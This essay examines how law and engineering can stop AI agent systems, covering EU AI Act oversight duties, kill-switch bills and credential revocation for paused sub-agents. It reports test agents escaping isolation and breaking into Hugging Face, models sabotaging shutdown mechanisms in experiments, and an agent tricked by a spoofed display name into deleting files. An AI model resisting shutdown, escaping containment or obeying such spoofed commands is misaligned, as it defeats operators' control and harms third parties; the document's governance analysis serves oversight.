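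This conclusion would rule out some existing arrangements for high-risk uses, such as messaging one of Anthropic's hosted agents to stop its workflow runs. The message is an instruction to the model, whereas an external constraint would be a control in the agent program that cancels the run regardless of the model's response.

They also ask when a change in an agent's behaviour makes it, in law, a different system. The Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change can require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

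- An agent chooses from a documented set of tools, or adapts to information within a session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- The system keeps learning after its release, so that the model itself changes. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
- The agent's behaviour drifts in ways nobody planned, for example because its memory builds up across sessions or it finds new ways to combine tools. This is the hardest case, because the provider may not notice the change.

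Nannini and colleagues do not discuss dormant instances here, but dormancy makes the third case worse. An instance that paused in March keeps its memory and task from then. If it resumes in June, the provider may have replaced the model and changed the tools, so the instance would run with a combination of memory, model and tools that nobody tested. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. A sensible extension would be to take a snapshot at each pause and check it again when the instance resumes.

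Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider that cannot trace this kind of drift cannot lawfully place a high-risk agent system on the EU market. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Their view is partly at odds with that of the other critics. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents badly and leaves too much uncontrolled, whereas Nannini and colleagues think its requirements already reach agents and are strict enough to keep some off the market.

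### What the draft standard and the Spanish guide specify

Legislators left the details of Article 14 to technical standards. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for high-risk systems. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but most will probably follow the standards to get this presumption.

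The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Older sources, including AESIA's guide and the paper by Nannini and colleagues, refer to prEN 18229-1 instead, because that draft was then meant to cover logging, transparency and oversight together. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German standards body, DIN, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

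The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, lists functions that let a designated person disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and a clause on "safe state transition". Other clauses cover reaction times, oversight measures that deployers carry out, and cases in which nobody can intervene in real time. No heading mentions agents, sub-agents, paused work or resumption, though a general clause could still cover them.

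The drafters probably did not overlook the issue altogether. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a web page on the draft, lists Enrico Panai as a convenor, and Panai also co-wrote Nannini's paper on agents. That paper criticises ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a separate international draft on human oversight, for assuming a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, which is not how systems work when agents start other agents.

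AESIA's guide is more explicit about stopping but does not mention sub-agents or paused processes either. It recommends that every system, whatever its level of autonomy, have a mechanism for "immediate deactivation" and a continuity plan for restoring the work it supports. The provider's manuals should describe how the deployer can interrupt the system. "Deactivation" sounds broader than interruption, and one could argue that a system with 150 instances ready to resume has not been deactivated. AESIA does not say so, and its two running examples, an insulin pump and a system for awarding public aid, do not start other agents.

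The guide also recommends that a person usually validate each action in high-risk uses before it takes effect. In the aid example, an official reviews families' applications one by one. If a public body built that system with agents, it could easily have one paused instance for every family waiting for a decision. AESIA's preferred form of oversight would therefore tend to produce many dormant instances, which makes the lack of a rule on stopping them more important.

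AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025 and planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus and as the European standards developed. A later edition could therefore fill the gap for Spain before a European standard does.

### What would settle the dispute

A finished standard is the most practical way to define a safe state and specify how a provider tests a stop. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the Commission to ensure that the standards committee covers agents explicitly, ideally before the high-risk duties begin, starting with how anyone can meet the oversight duties for autonomous agents. Nugteren also wants standards bodies to develop verifiable identifiers for agents and logging that works across providers, but prefers practical pilots before anyone settles the rules. None of the brief's nine recommendations is for a stop command that works across companies.

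There may not be much time for pilots. Under an exceptional procedure for delayed drafts, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a comment submitted in September 2026 asking for a rule on paused instances might not affect the first edition. Progress has been slow. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the first standard under the Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal only in October. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the bodies write these standards.

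A standard that ignored dormant instances could do more harm than having no standard. A provider whose stop button stopped only running agents could comply fully with that standard and claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that disagreed would then have to show that the standard itself did not satisfy Article 14.

Commission guidance would be better suited to the questions about what the Act means. The Commission already has to write guidelines on Article 14 and on the duties of deployers and suppliers. In them, it could state that a high-risk system remains in use until its deployer retires it or suspends its use, even when no instance is running, and that a stop must prevent instances from resuming until an authorised person lifts it. It could also confirm AESIA's view that deployers must carry out the oversight measures in their instructions. The guidelines would not bind a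 court, but national authorities would probably follow them, and providers would know what to build.

Guidance could not create a new binding duty to confirm that a system has stopped. If the existing duties do not imply one, legislators would have to add it. The AI Office could also write voluntary contract terms for suppliers under Article 25, with a clause on who cancels timers and who blocks checkpoints from resuming.

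Only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively settle what Article 14 means, and it is unlikely to rule soon. The duties for recruitment systems begin in December 2027. A dispute would have to arise after that, and a national court would normally have to refer it to the Court, so a judgment before 2029 would be quick. The clearest test case would involve an applicant rejected by an instance that resumed the morning after a recruiter had pressed stop.

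## The view that the law must say who can stop what

Suppose a court ruled that the AI Act covers every paused instance and every sub-agent. The recruiter in the invented CV-screening case still could not halt the four instances at the assessment firm. If a vendor runs the timers, the recruiter could not cancel those either. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks that talk of kill switches hides this problem. A switch is only a device, and somebody also needs the authority and a good enough reason to use it. He therefore treats stopping as a legal institution and asks four questions about it:

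- What can people interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to interrupt it, and who can object?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide on a stop or dispute one?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator, but people can still fail to stop it promptly. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked and anyone could press it. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

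It is much harder to say who can stop what in an agent system. In the CV-screening case, the recruiter has the evidence and the employer has authority over its own staff and data. But a vendor may control the timers and the assessment firm controls its four instances, so nobody can stop the whole system. The applicants might notice the pattern first, but they have little say in whether anyone stops the system.

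### Six places to halt an agent system

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent system. A different organisation may control each one, and something survives a halt at every one.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What survives a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued, which other software may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
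| The server that runs the agent program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program itself, which someone can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent program, with tool calls already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors that customers already own, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has done in other systems, though the logs may be damaged |

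A halt at any of these sites also leaves finished work in place, such as messages sent, payments made and records changed.

An incident in July 2026 showed that the company that notices a problem with AI agents may not be the one that controls them. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, but could act only on its own systems. OpenAI controlled the agents but didn't know it had a reason to act until it traced the intrusion to them four days later. The agents' message channel was a seventh place to intervene, and Perez says that no instrument he surveyed addresses it.

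Perez's list covers running systems. For dormant instances, the database that holds the checkpoints and the scheduler that sets off the timers matter at least as much, but he doesn't list either as a separate site. He does recognise that a halted system leaves scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

In the CV-screening case, if the employer's technicians shut down the server that runs the agent program, the 21 running instances halt. The 150 checkpoints survive if they are in a separate database, and a replacement server can load them the next day. If the model provider stops answering requests instead, the 25 timers still go off. The agent program then gets an error from the model and may keep trying until the service returns.

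### What forty instruments require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, a treaty, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding stop requirement. He counts a requirement as binding if it empowers a public authority to order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or makes a company build the ability to halt into its system.

Only three of the seven are aimed at a running system: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four act on a service or on someone's use of it. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the system so it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone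 else.

The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has a stop duty, and several others are voluntary documents, which cannot bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry would give seven of 28.

The gaps in the seven are more worrying than their small number. Perez found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. None specifies who may let a system return to service, or on what evidence. This second omission matters a great deal for dormant instances, because they are built to resume. In the EU, private parties also control the stop button, and no public authority may press it.

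Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their own frameworks to delay or withhold development or deployment in some circumstances, but Perez found nothing in the frameworks about halting a model that is already running. Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code 1,400 incidents, and he settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

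In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

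In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but did not exist. Perez found that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. These figures differ greatly between kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
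|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act by themselves | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The headline result supports the claim that law is what is missing, but the bottom row does not, because the technology to stop agentic systems was usually missing. Perez accepts this and reasonably concludes that the law should first require companies to build and maintain the ability to stop their systems.

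Even that row provides little evidence about systems with hundreds of instances, because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 cases with missing technology involved software agents. The database can't yet tell us much about whether anyone could have stopped a fleet of paused sub-agents.

The study has other limits, most of which Perez sets out himself:

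- The database contains only reported incidents. If someone quietly stops a system before it does harm, the case is less likely to appear, so 80% is not an estimate for AI systems in general.
- A withdrawal after the harm was complete does not count as a stop. A security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is in the 80%.
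- The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. How autonomous a system was is among the least reliable classifications, and the table above depends on it.
- Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them.
- He classed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority. Anyone who thinks the real obstacle is that platforms cannot screen such content reliably would move many of the 506 into the other column.

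The figures for missing authority are therefore the least reliable. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping is more reliable, although it also covers only reported incidents.

### Korea, Vietnam and two American bills

Two Asian laws already give public authorities the power to stop AI systems, and two American bills would have specified in more detail what has to stop.

| Law or bill | Status | Who can order or carry out a stop | When |
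|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies can require it | After a serious incident |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer | Under conditions the developer sets in advance |
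| United States, AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a "covered incident" |

In Korea, an agency can ask a developer, a provider or a user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This would help where several companies share a system, since an agency could send one request to the employer and another to the assessment firm. But the power covers only threats to life or body, so it would not apply to unfair scores in the CV-screening case. Perez points out that the power is also spread across the whole central government, with no institution dedicated to it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how an emergency shutdown might work but does not add a power to stop a running system.

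The Korean provisions that Perez quotes refer to the "operation" of a technology and to providing services. Those terms fit running sub-agents and copies in service reasonably well but fit a checkpoint less well, though an official could argue that a timer due to go off tonight is part of the operation.

Perez thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national instrument he surveyed. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. An authority can still request that these systems be suspended or shut down if it determines that they risk causing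 serious harm.

The terms "suspension" and "recall" suit dormant instances better than "shutdown" does. A provider can hardly be said to have suspended a system if 150 parts of it can still resume, and a recall would naturally extend to copies that customers hold. It is harder to tell whether the duty covers sub-agents at another company, because it concerns "the system" and someone would first have to decide whether they are part of it.

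California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Perez reports that this meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and of every derivative the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed shutdown capabilities in some circumstances.

This definition comes closest to dealing with copies. A derivative would most naturally include a modified copy, but the definition covers only what the developer controls, which excludes files that other people have downloaded. After a shutdown, sub-agents running on the model would have stopped getting answers from it. But the definition covers models and not the agent programs around them, so paused instances could have resumed on another company's model, as they could after a model is withdrawn under the AI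 Act.

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), terminate users' access, suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern", and shut the system down. The bill applies to a system if its development took more than $100 million of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

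The sponsors had agents in mind and mentioned "agentic" systems in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that "operates autonomously" by using AI, which describes an agent program fairly well. If a large developer hosts both the model and the agents, an order to shut the system down could therefore cover sub-agents. The power to suspend a use pattern might let the company cut off one faulty agent system without affecting its other customers.

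The bill does not mention saved state, timers or the resumption of paused work, and it does not define "shut down". An employer that builds its own screening agents on a large company's model and uses them only internally would not be a covered entity, so nobody could order it to deal with its checkpoints. The bill also asks the Secretary to consider a measure that would move operations that depend on a stopped system to a backup or an earlier version. This might even let dormant instances resume on an older model.

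After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this by audit, inspection or another forensic review. This improves on the AI Act, which requires no such confirmation. But the audit would only test compliance with the order, so a company ordered to stop inference could pass with every checkpoint intact.

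The bill might also miss incidents like the one that prompted it. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached another company's servers, but the bill should settle this explicitly.

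In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which has endorsed the bill, hopes the new Congress will take it up. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, so even a bill with a Republican co-sponsor might not become law.

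### Objections to statutory shutdown powers

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered the largest and most expensive ones. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

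This is a good objection, and it also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. A small model can reject job applicants unfairly, and its paused instances are no easier to find than a large model's. The bill's supporters can answer that the Secretary would update the definitions every year and consider both what systems can do and the cost of compliance. Perez has a better answer, to put the duty on whoever controls each site instead of only on the developers of the largest models.

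Other critics object that the proposals leave too much open. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Perez would agree with almost all of that and treats it as a reason to write more detailed law, but someone less confident in Congress could just as well treat it as a reason to wait.

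The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) says the bill was inspired by science fiction about a rogue AI that locks out its operators. But agents had just broken out of a test and into another company's systems, so the risk was not purely fictional. Semafor raised a more practical doubt, that capable models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch.

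Laboratory experiments give this doubt some support. Perez cites a study of thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. But in a test built from ordinary, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time, and he found only two cases of resistance among his 1,213 incidents. He replies that a stop should never depend on the agent's cooperation. A model that resists shutdown can only produce text, and someone can still revoke a credential or close an account in the ordinary software around it.

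#### Stops that do harm

Stopping a widely used system can hurt people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes concerns about business continuity if the government orders a model shut down.

Something close to a test has already happened. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Global access returned on 1 July.

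Opponents can cite this as evidence of what officials will do with a shutdown power, though supporters can reply that officials did it through export controls, without a kill switch law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power here but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Even Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, if it does so through a transparent statutory process.

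The AI Kill Switch Act's process is only moderately reassuring. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. Perez proposes that each order should give reasons, identify the activity to stop, state the conditions for resuming, and lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary.

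Conditions for resuming would matter more for agents than for chatbots. If a model is unavailable for three weeks, a chatbot user opens a new conversation afterwards, but an agent instance may resume a task that has since become pointless or harmful, and thousands might do so in the same hour. A badly planned stop could therefore leave many dormant instances with out-of-date instructions, all set to resume when the model returns.

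#### Stops that the wrong person orders

Attackers can also use a channel built for stopping agents. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

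These cases rule out some designs for stop channels, but they don't show that stop channels are a mistake. Perez wants the recipient of a stop command to check who sent it and whether that person has authority over the activity. The check and the mechanism that carries out the command should both work independently of the agent. For a system of 200 instances, this suggests a separate control service that every instance must obey, instead of 200 agents that each judge whether a message is genuine.

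Every check delays a stop, so a sensible compromise would be to let many people order a short, reversible pause but require stronger proof for a lasting shutdown or a restart.

### A stop plan that names people

Perez would require whoever controls each site to maintain a way to stop the system and to use it when ordered. A public agency would have emergency power over the infrastructure, including computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. Before deployment, a common plan would bind everyone whose help is needed to stop the system.

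Voluntary cooperation probably would not be enough. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A company that loses money when its agents stop has even less reason to cooperate.

For a system with dormant instances, a plan could meet these requirements, each of which an auditor could check:

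- It lists every site from which the system can act or resume, including the checkpoint store and the scheduler, and names the organisation and the person on duty for each.
- It states who may order a pause, a lasting stop and a restart, and how recipients verify each order.
- For each site, it records what survives a halt there and who must deal with it.
- It specifies the evidence needed before anyone lets dormant instances resume.
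- Every supplier that controls a listed site has signed it and has agreed to a response time.

The auditor could then run a drill in which a recruiter orders a stop on a Friday evening. The auditor would check whether the assessment firm's four instances halt within the agreed time and whether any of the 25 timers still goes off on Saturday.

The plan would fail for any instance that nobody had listed. Some engineers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. If an agent's credentials worked the same way, a forgotten checkpoint would be unable to do anything when started unless somebody had renewed its permissions.

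## The view that permissions should be stopped rather than instances

A stop plan works only for the places listed in it, and supporters of the fourth view doubt that the list will ever be complete. An agent instance does harm through other systems, such as a mail server, a payment service or an applicant database, and most of these check credentials before they act. If the law required companies to be able to withdraw an agent's credentials quickly and completely, nobody would have to find every instance first.

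### Why credentials might be easier to regulate

Halting instances one at a time is hardest when there are many and each runs only briefly. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that short-lived agents can take actions with lasting effects. By the time an administrator has identified the instance that sent a wrong email, it may have finished and ten others may have started. Surapani and colleagues would therefore control each attempt to use a tool. They treat the model's choice of tool as a proposal, and say software outside the model should check it against what a person authorised. The check works equally well for an instance that has run all day and one that has just resumed after a month dormant.

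Stopping permissions also suits systems split between companies. In the invented CV-screening case, the employer can bar the assessment firm's four instances from its applicant database without asking the firm.

An instance without permissions can still do some work. A sub-agent that has already loaded ten CVs could continue scoring them, although it could not save the scores to the employer's records. A provider that relied on revocation alone would therefore have to argue that a system that is still computing has "come to a halt", as the AI Act requires. That argument is weak for the 21 running instances but much stronger for the 175 dormant ones, which are not executing and only need to be kept from acting again.

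*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) sets out the identity approach in detail. Written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, it treats a company's agent as a non-human employee who needs an account, limited access and a proper process for leaving. South thinks humans cannot approve every action, because people who face thousands of requests start approving them by reflex. He proposes that administrators instead set limits in advance, for example on spending or access to data, and that software enforce them. This would leave fewer instances paused for approval than validating each action, as Spain's AESIA recommends.

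Stopping permissions rather than instances still requires someone to tell the instances apart. South, citing *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) by Chan and colleagues, writes that identifying agents will involve knowing which specific instance took an action. A law that regulated credentials would need to require a separate one for each instance, or at least for each task, even where the instances share an identity. Otherwise, stopping the faulty scoring would also stop the harmless reminders.

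The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet taken a position on this. In the NIST draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task, and how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They are considering standards including SCIM, which companies use to create and remove user accounts across many systems at once.

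The planned practice guide would not be binding. It would first cover agents inside a company and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The concept paper does not discuss how to shut agents down or what should happen to paused ones. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI).

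### Revoking credentials and removing an identity

South distinguishes revocation, which invalidates an agent's active credentials, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all associated access. After revocation alone, an identity may keep its registration and trust relationships with other systems. South calls a compromised identity in this state "a dormant but persistent threat".

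It can also be a threat without an attacker. Suppose the employer's technicians cancel every access token at two o'clock but leave the sub-agents' shared identity registered. At nine the next morning, a timer goes off and the agent program starts the instance. The program presents the identity's long-term key to the company's login service and receives a new token, because the identity is still registered. Disabling the identity, as Microsoft allows, would have prevented this until someone enabled it again.

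To de-provision an agent, the login service deletes its identity, which also invalidates its credentials, and notifies every connected system so that each removes the agent from its access lists. Someone then has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned. The tools for this are immature. The extension of SCIM to cover agents was still experimental when South wrote.

Deleting too much can also be a mistake, because an investigator may need to know what the identity did. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an organisation can stop using one without destroying its audit records. This fits South's approach if the organisation removes the identity's access everywhere and keeps its history.

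Surapani and colleagues would revoke credentials routinely as well as in emergencies, for example when a task ends, someone cancels a workflow, or the model or its instructions change. The last of these would be especially useful for dormant instances, because an instance that woke under a new model would have no valid credentials until somebody approved the change. This would deal with part of the drift that worries Nannini and colleagues.

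None of this works for agents that have no identity of their own. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents" and note that they may run on a person's delegated access or a shared key. According to South, agents that operate a web browser get around the usual controls because websites can hardly distinguish them from the user. Revoking such an agent's access could lock the recruiter out of their own account. The law would first have to require agents to use separate credentials.

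### How long an agent can act after a stop

Some designers would rather let credentials expire than build a system for revoking them. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, favors tokens that last less than an hour. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example lifetime. An agent that needs longer has to request a new token, so an administrator can stop the agent by having the request refused.

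Stopping permissions gets harder when agents can issue credentials to their own sub-agents. Suppose every credential lasts 15 minutes, and an agent can issue new ones until its own expires. The orchestrator renews its credential at 2:00, and a moment later the recruiter presses stop, which makes the login service refuse all further renewals. Just before 2:15, the orchestrator issues a credential to a sub-agent, which issues one to its own sub-agent just before 2:30.

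| Agent | Latest expiry with fresh 15-minute credentials | Latest expiry if capped at the parent's |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 2:15 | 2:15 |
| Sub-agent | 2:30 | 2:15 |
| Sub-agent's own sub-agent | 2:45 | 2:15 |

A chain of three levels can therefore continue for 45 minutes after the stop. The delay is the number of levels multiplied by the lifetime of a credential, so without a limit on levels, the chain can continue forever. If no credential may expire later than its parent's, the delay is 15 minutes regardless of the number of levels.

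Several designs include this cap, but a legal version would need careful wording. A rule that a child's credential may last no longer than its parent's would permit the 45-minute chain, because every credential in it lasts 15 minutes. The rule has to compare expiry times instead, as Sharma and Shah do. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, similarly limits a child to its parent's remaining lifetime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a formula that compares lifetimes, but explains that a child's permission can expire earlier than its parent's but not later. An auditor could test the cap by pressing stop and trying the lowest sub-agent's credential 16 minutes later.

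An agent can still do a lot in fifteen minutes. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the number of operations an agent can perform on out-of-date authority. This is the agent's rate of work multiplied by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the time a revocation takes to arrive. An agent that acts once a second, with a 15-minute credential and a one-minute delay, could take 960 more actions. South thinks expiry times work poorly for such fast agents and would limit the number of operations instead. For example, a sub-agent waiting to send one letter could have a credential that works once.

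Revocation would take effect sooner if it were checked at every use. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that checks every link between an agent and its original source of authority, and never relies on the result of an earlier check. However, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* explains that such checks slow each transaction, and that each added level of delegation increases the delay.

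Another method ties a sub-agent's credentials to regular proof that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that this limits the "zombie window" in which orphaned agents can act. The method may suit dormant systems less well, since an orchestrator paused overnight for good reason might send no proof, and all its sub-agents would then lose their credentials.

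Long pauses are a problem for every kind of short-lived credential. Reid and colleagues say that these credentials do not work well with long-running agents. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. It needs a lasting identity of its own, which also makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

In the CV-screening case, the credentials of all 150 paused instances will have expired by the next morning, but expiry won't stop the instances if clicking "approve" automatically fetches new credentials. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* treats long-lasting permission as a series of renewals by a controller, each visible in the audit records. For expiry to stop the instances, the controller must also check at each renewal whether a stop is still in effect.

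### Agents that several others have authorised

Withdrawing permissions is simplest when every agent has one parent. In *AgentKernel*, revoking a parent's credential immediately invalidates the credentials of every agent below it. But two departments may use the same agent, and revoking a whole branch's credentials then stops work unrelated to the fault.

Suppose the employer authorises two orchestrators, one that screens applicants and one that sets up new staff. Both authorise the same document-checking agent, which authorises a translation agent. If the recruiter withdraws the screening orchestrator's link to the document checker and the whole branch is cancelled, the document checker and the translator are both cut off. New staff can then no longer submit their papers, although nobody has complained about the system that sets them up.

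Liu and colleagues propose a rule that would keep both agents. The software first finds every agent it can reach by following authorisations down from the employer. It then removes the withdrawn link and searches again. Only agents reached the first time but not the second lose their permissions. In the notation of *VERA*, these agents are reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}), where G is the whole graph of authorisations, e is the withdrawn link and the backslash means "without".

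| Links withdrawn | Agents that lose permission if the branch is cancelled | Agents that lose permission under VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Screening to document checker | Document checker, translator | None |
| Screening to document checker, and new staff to document checker | Document checker, translator | Document checker, translator |

The software has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If it calculated the effect of each withdrawal in the second row separately and combined the results, it would remove nobody, because each calculation would still include the other link. Liu and colleagues found that this mistake left some agents wrongly authorised in about 21% of cases on randomly generated graphs. The mistake could easily happen in an emergency, when administrators withdraw many permissions at once.

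Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with more than one parent. They selected 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA's rule preserved the agent in all 320, while cancelling the branch cancelled it every time. A third method, which cancelled agents only within one organisation, missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects should have reached another organisation. The researchers designed the workloads, so the results are weak evidence of how often real companies share agents.

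VERA's rule works only if either parent's authorisation is enough. If company policy requires both departments to agree, losing one department's approval should end the document checker's permission, and the software would need a different formula. The rule is also wrong if the document checker itself is faulty, because the employer should then revoke all of that agent's permissions, whoever authorised it.

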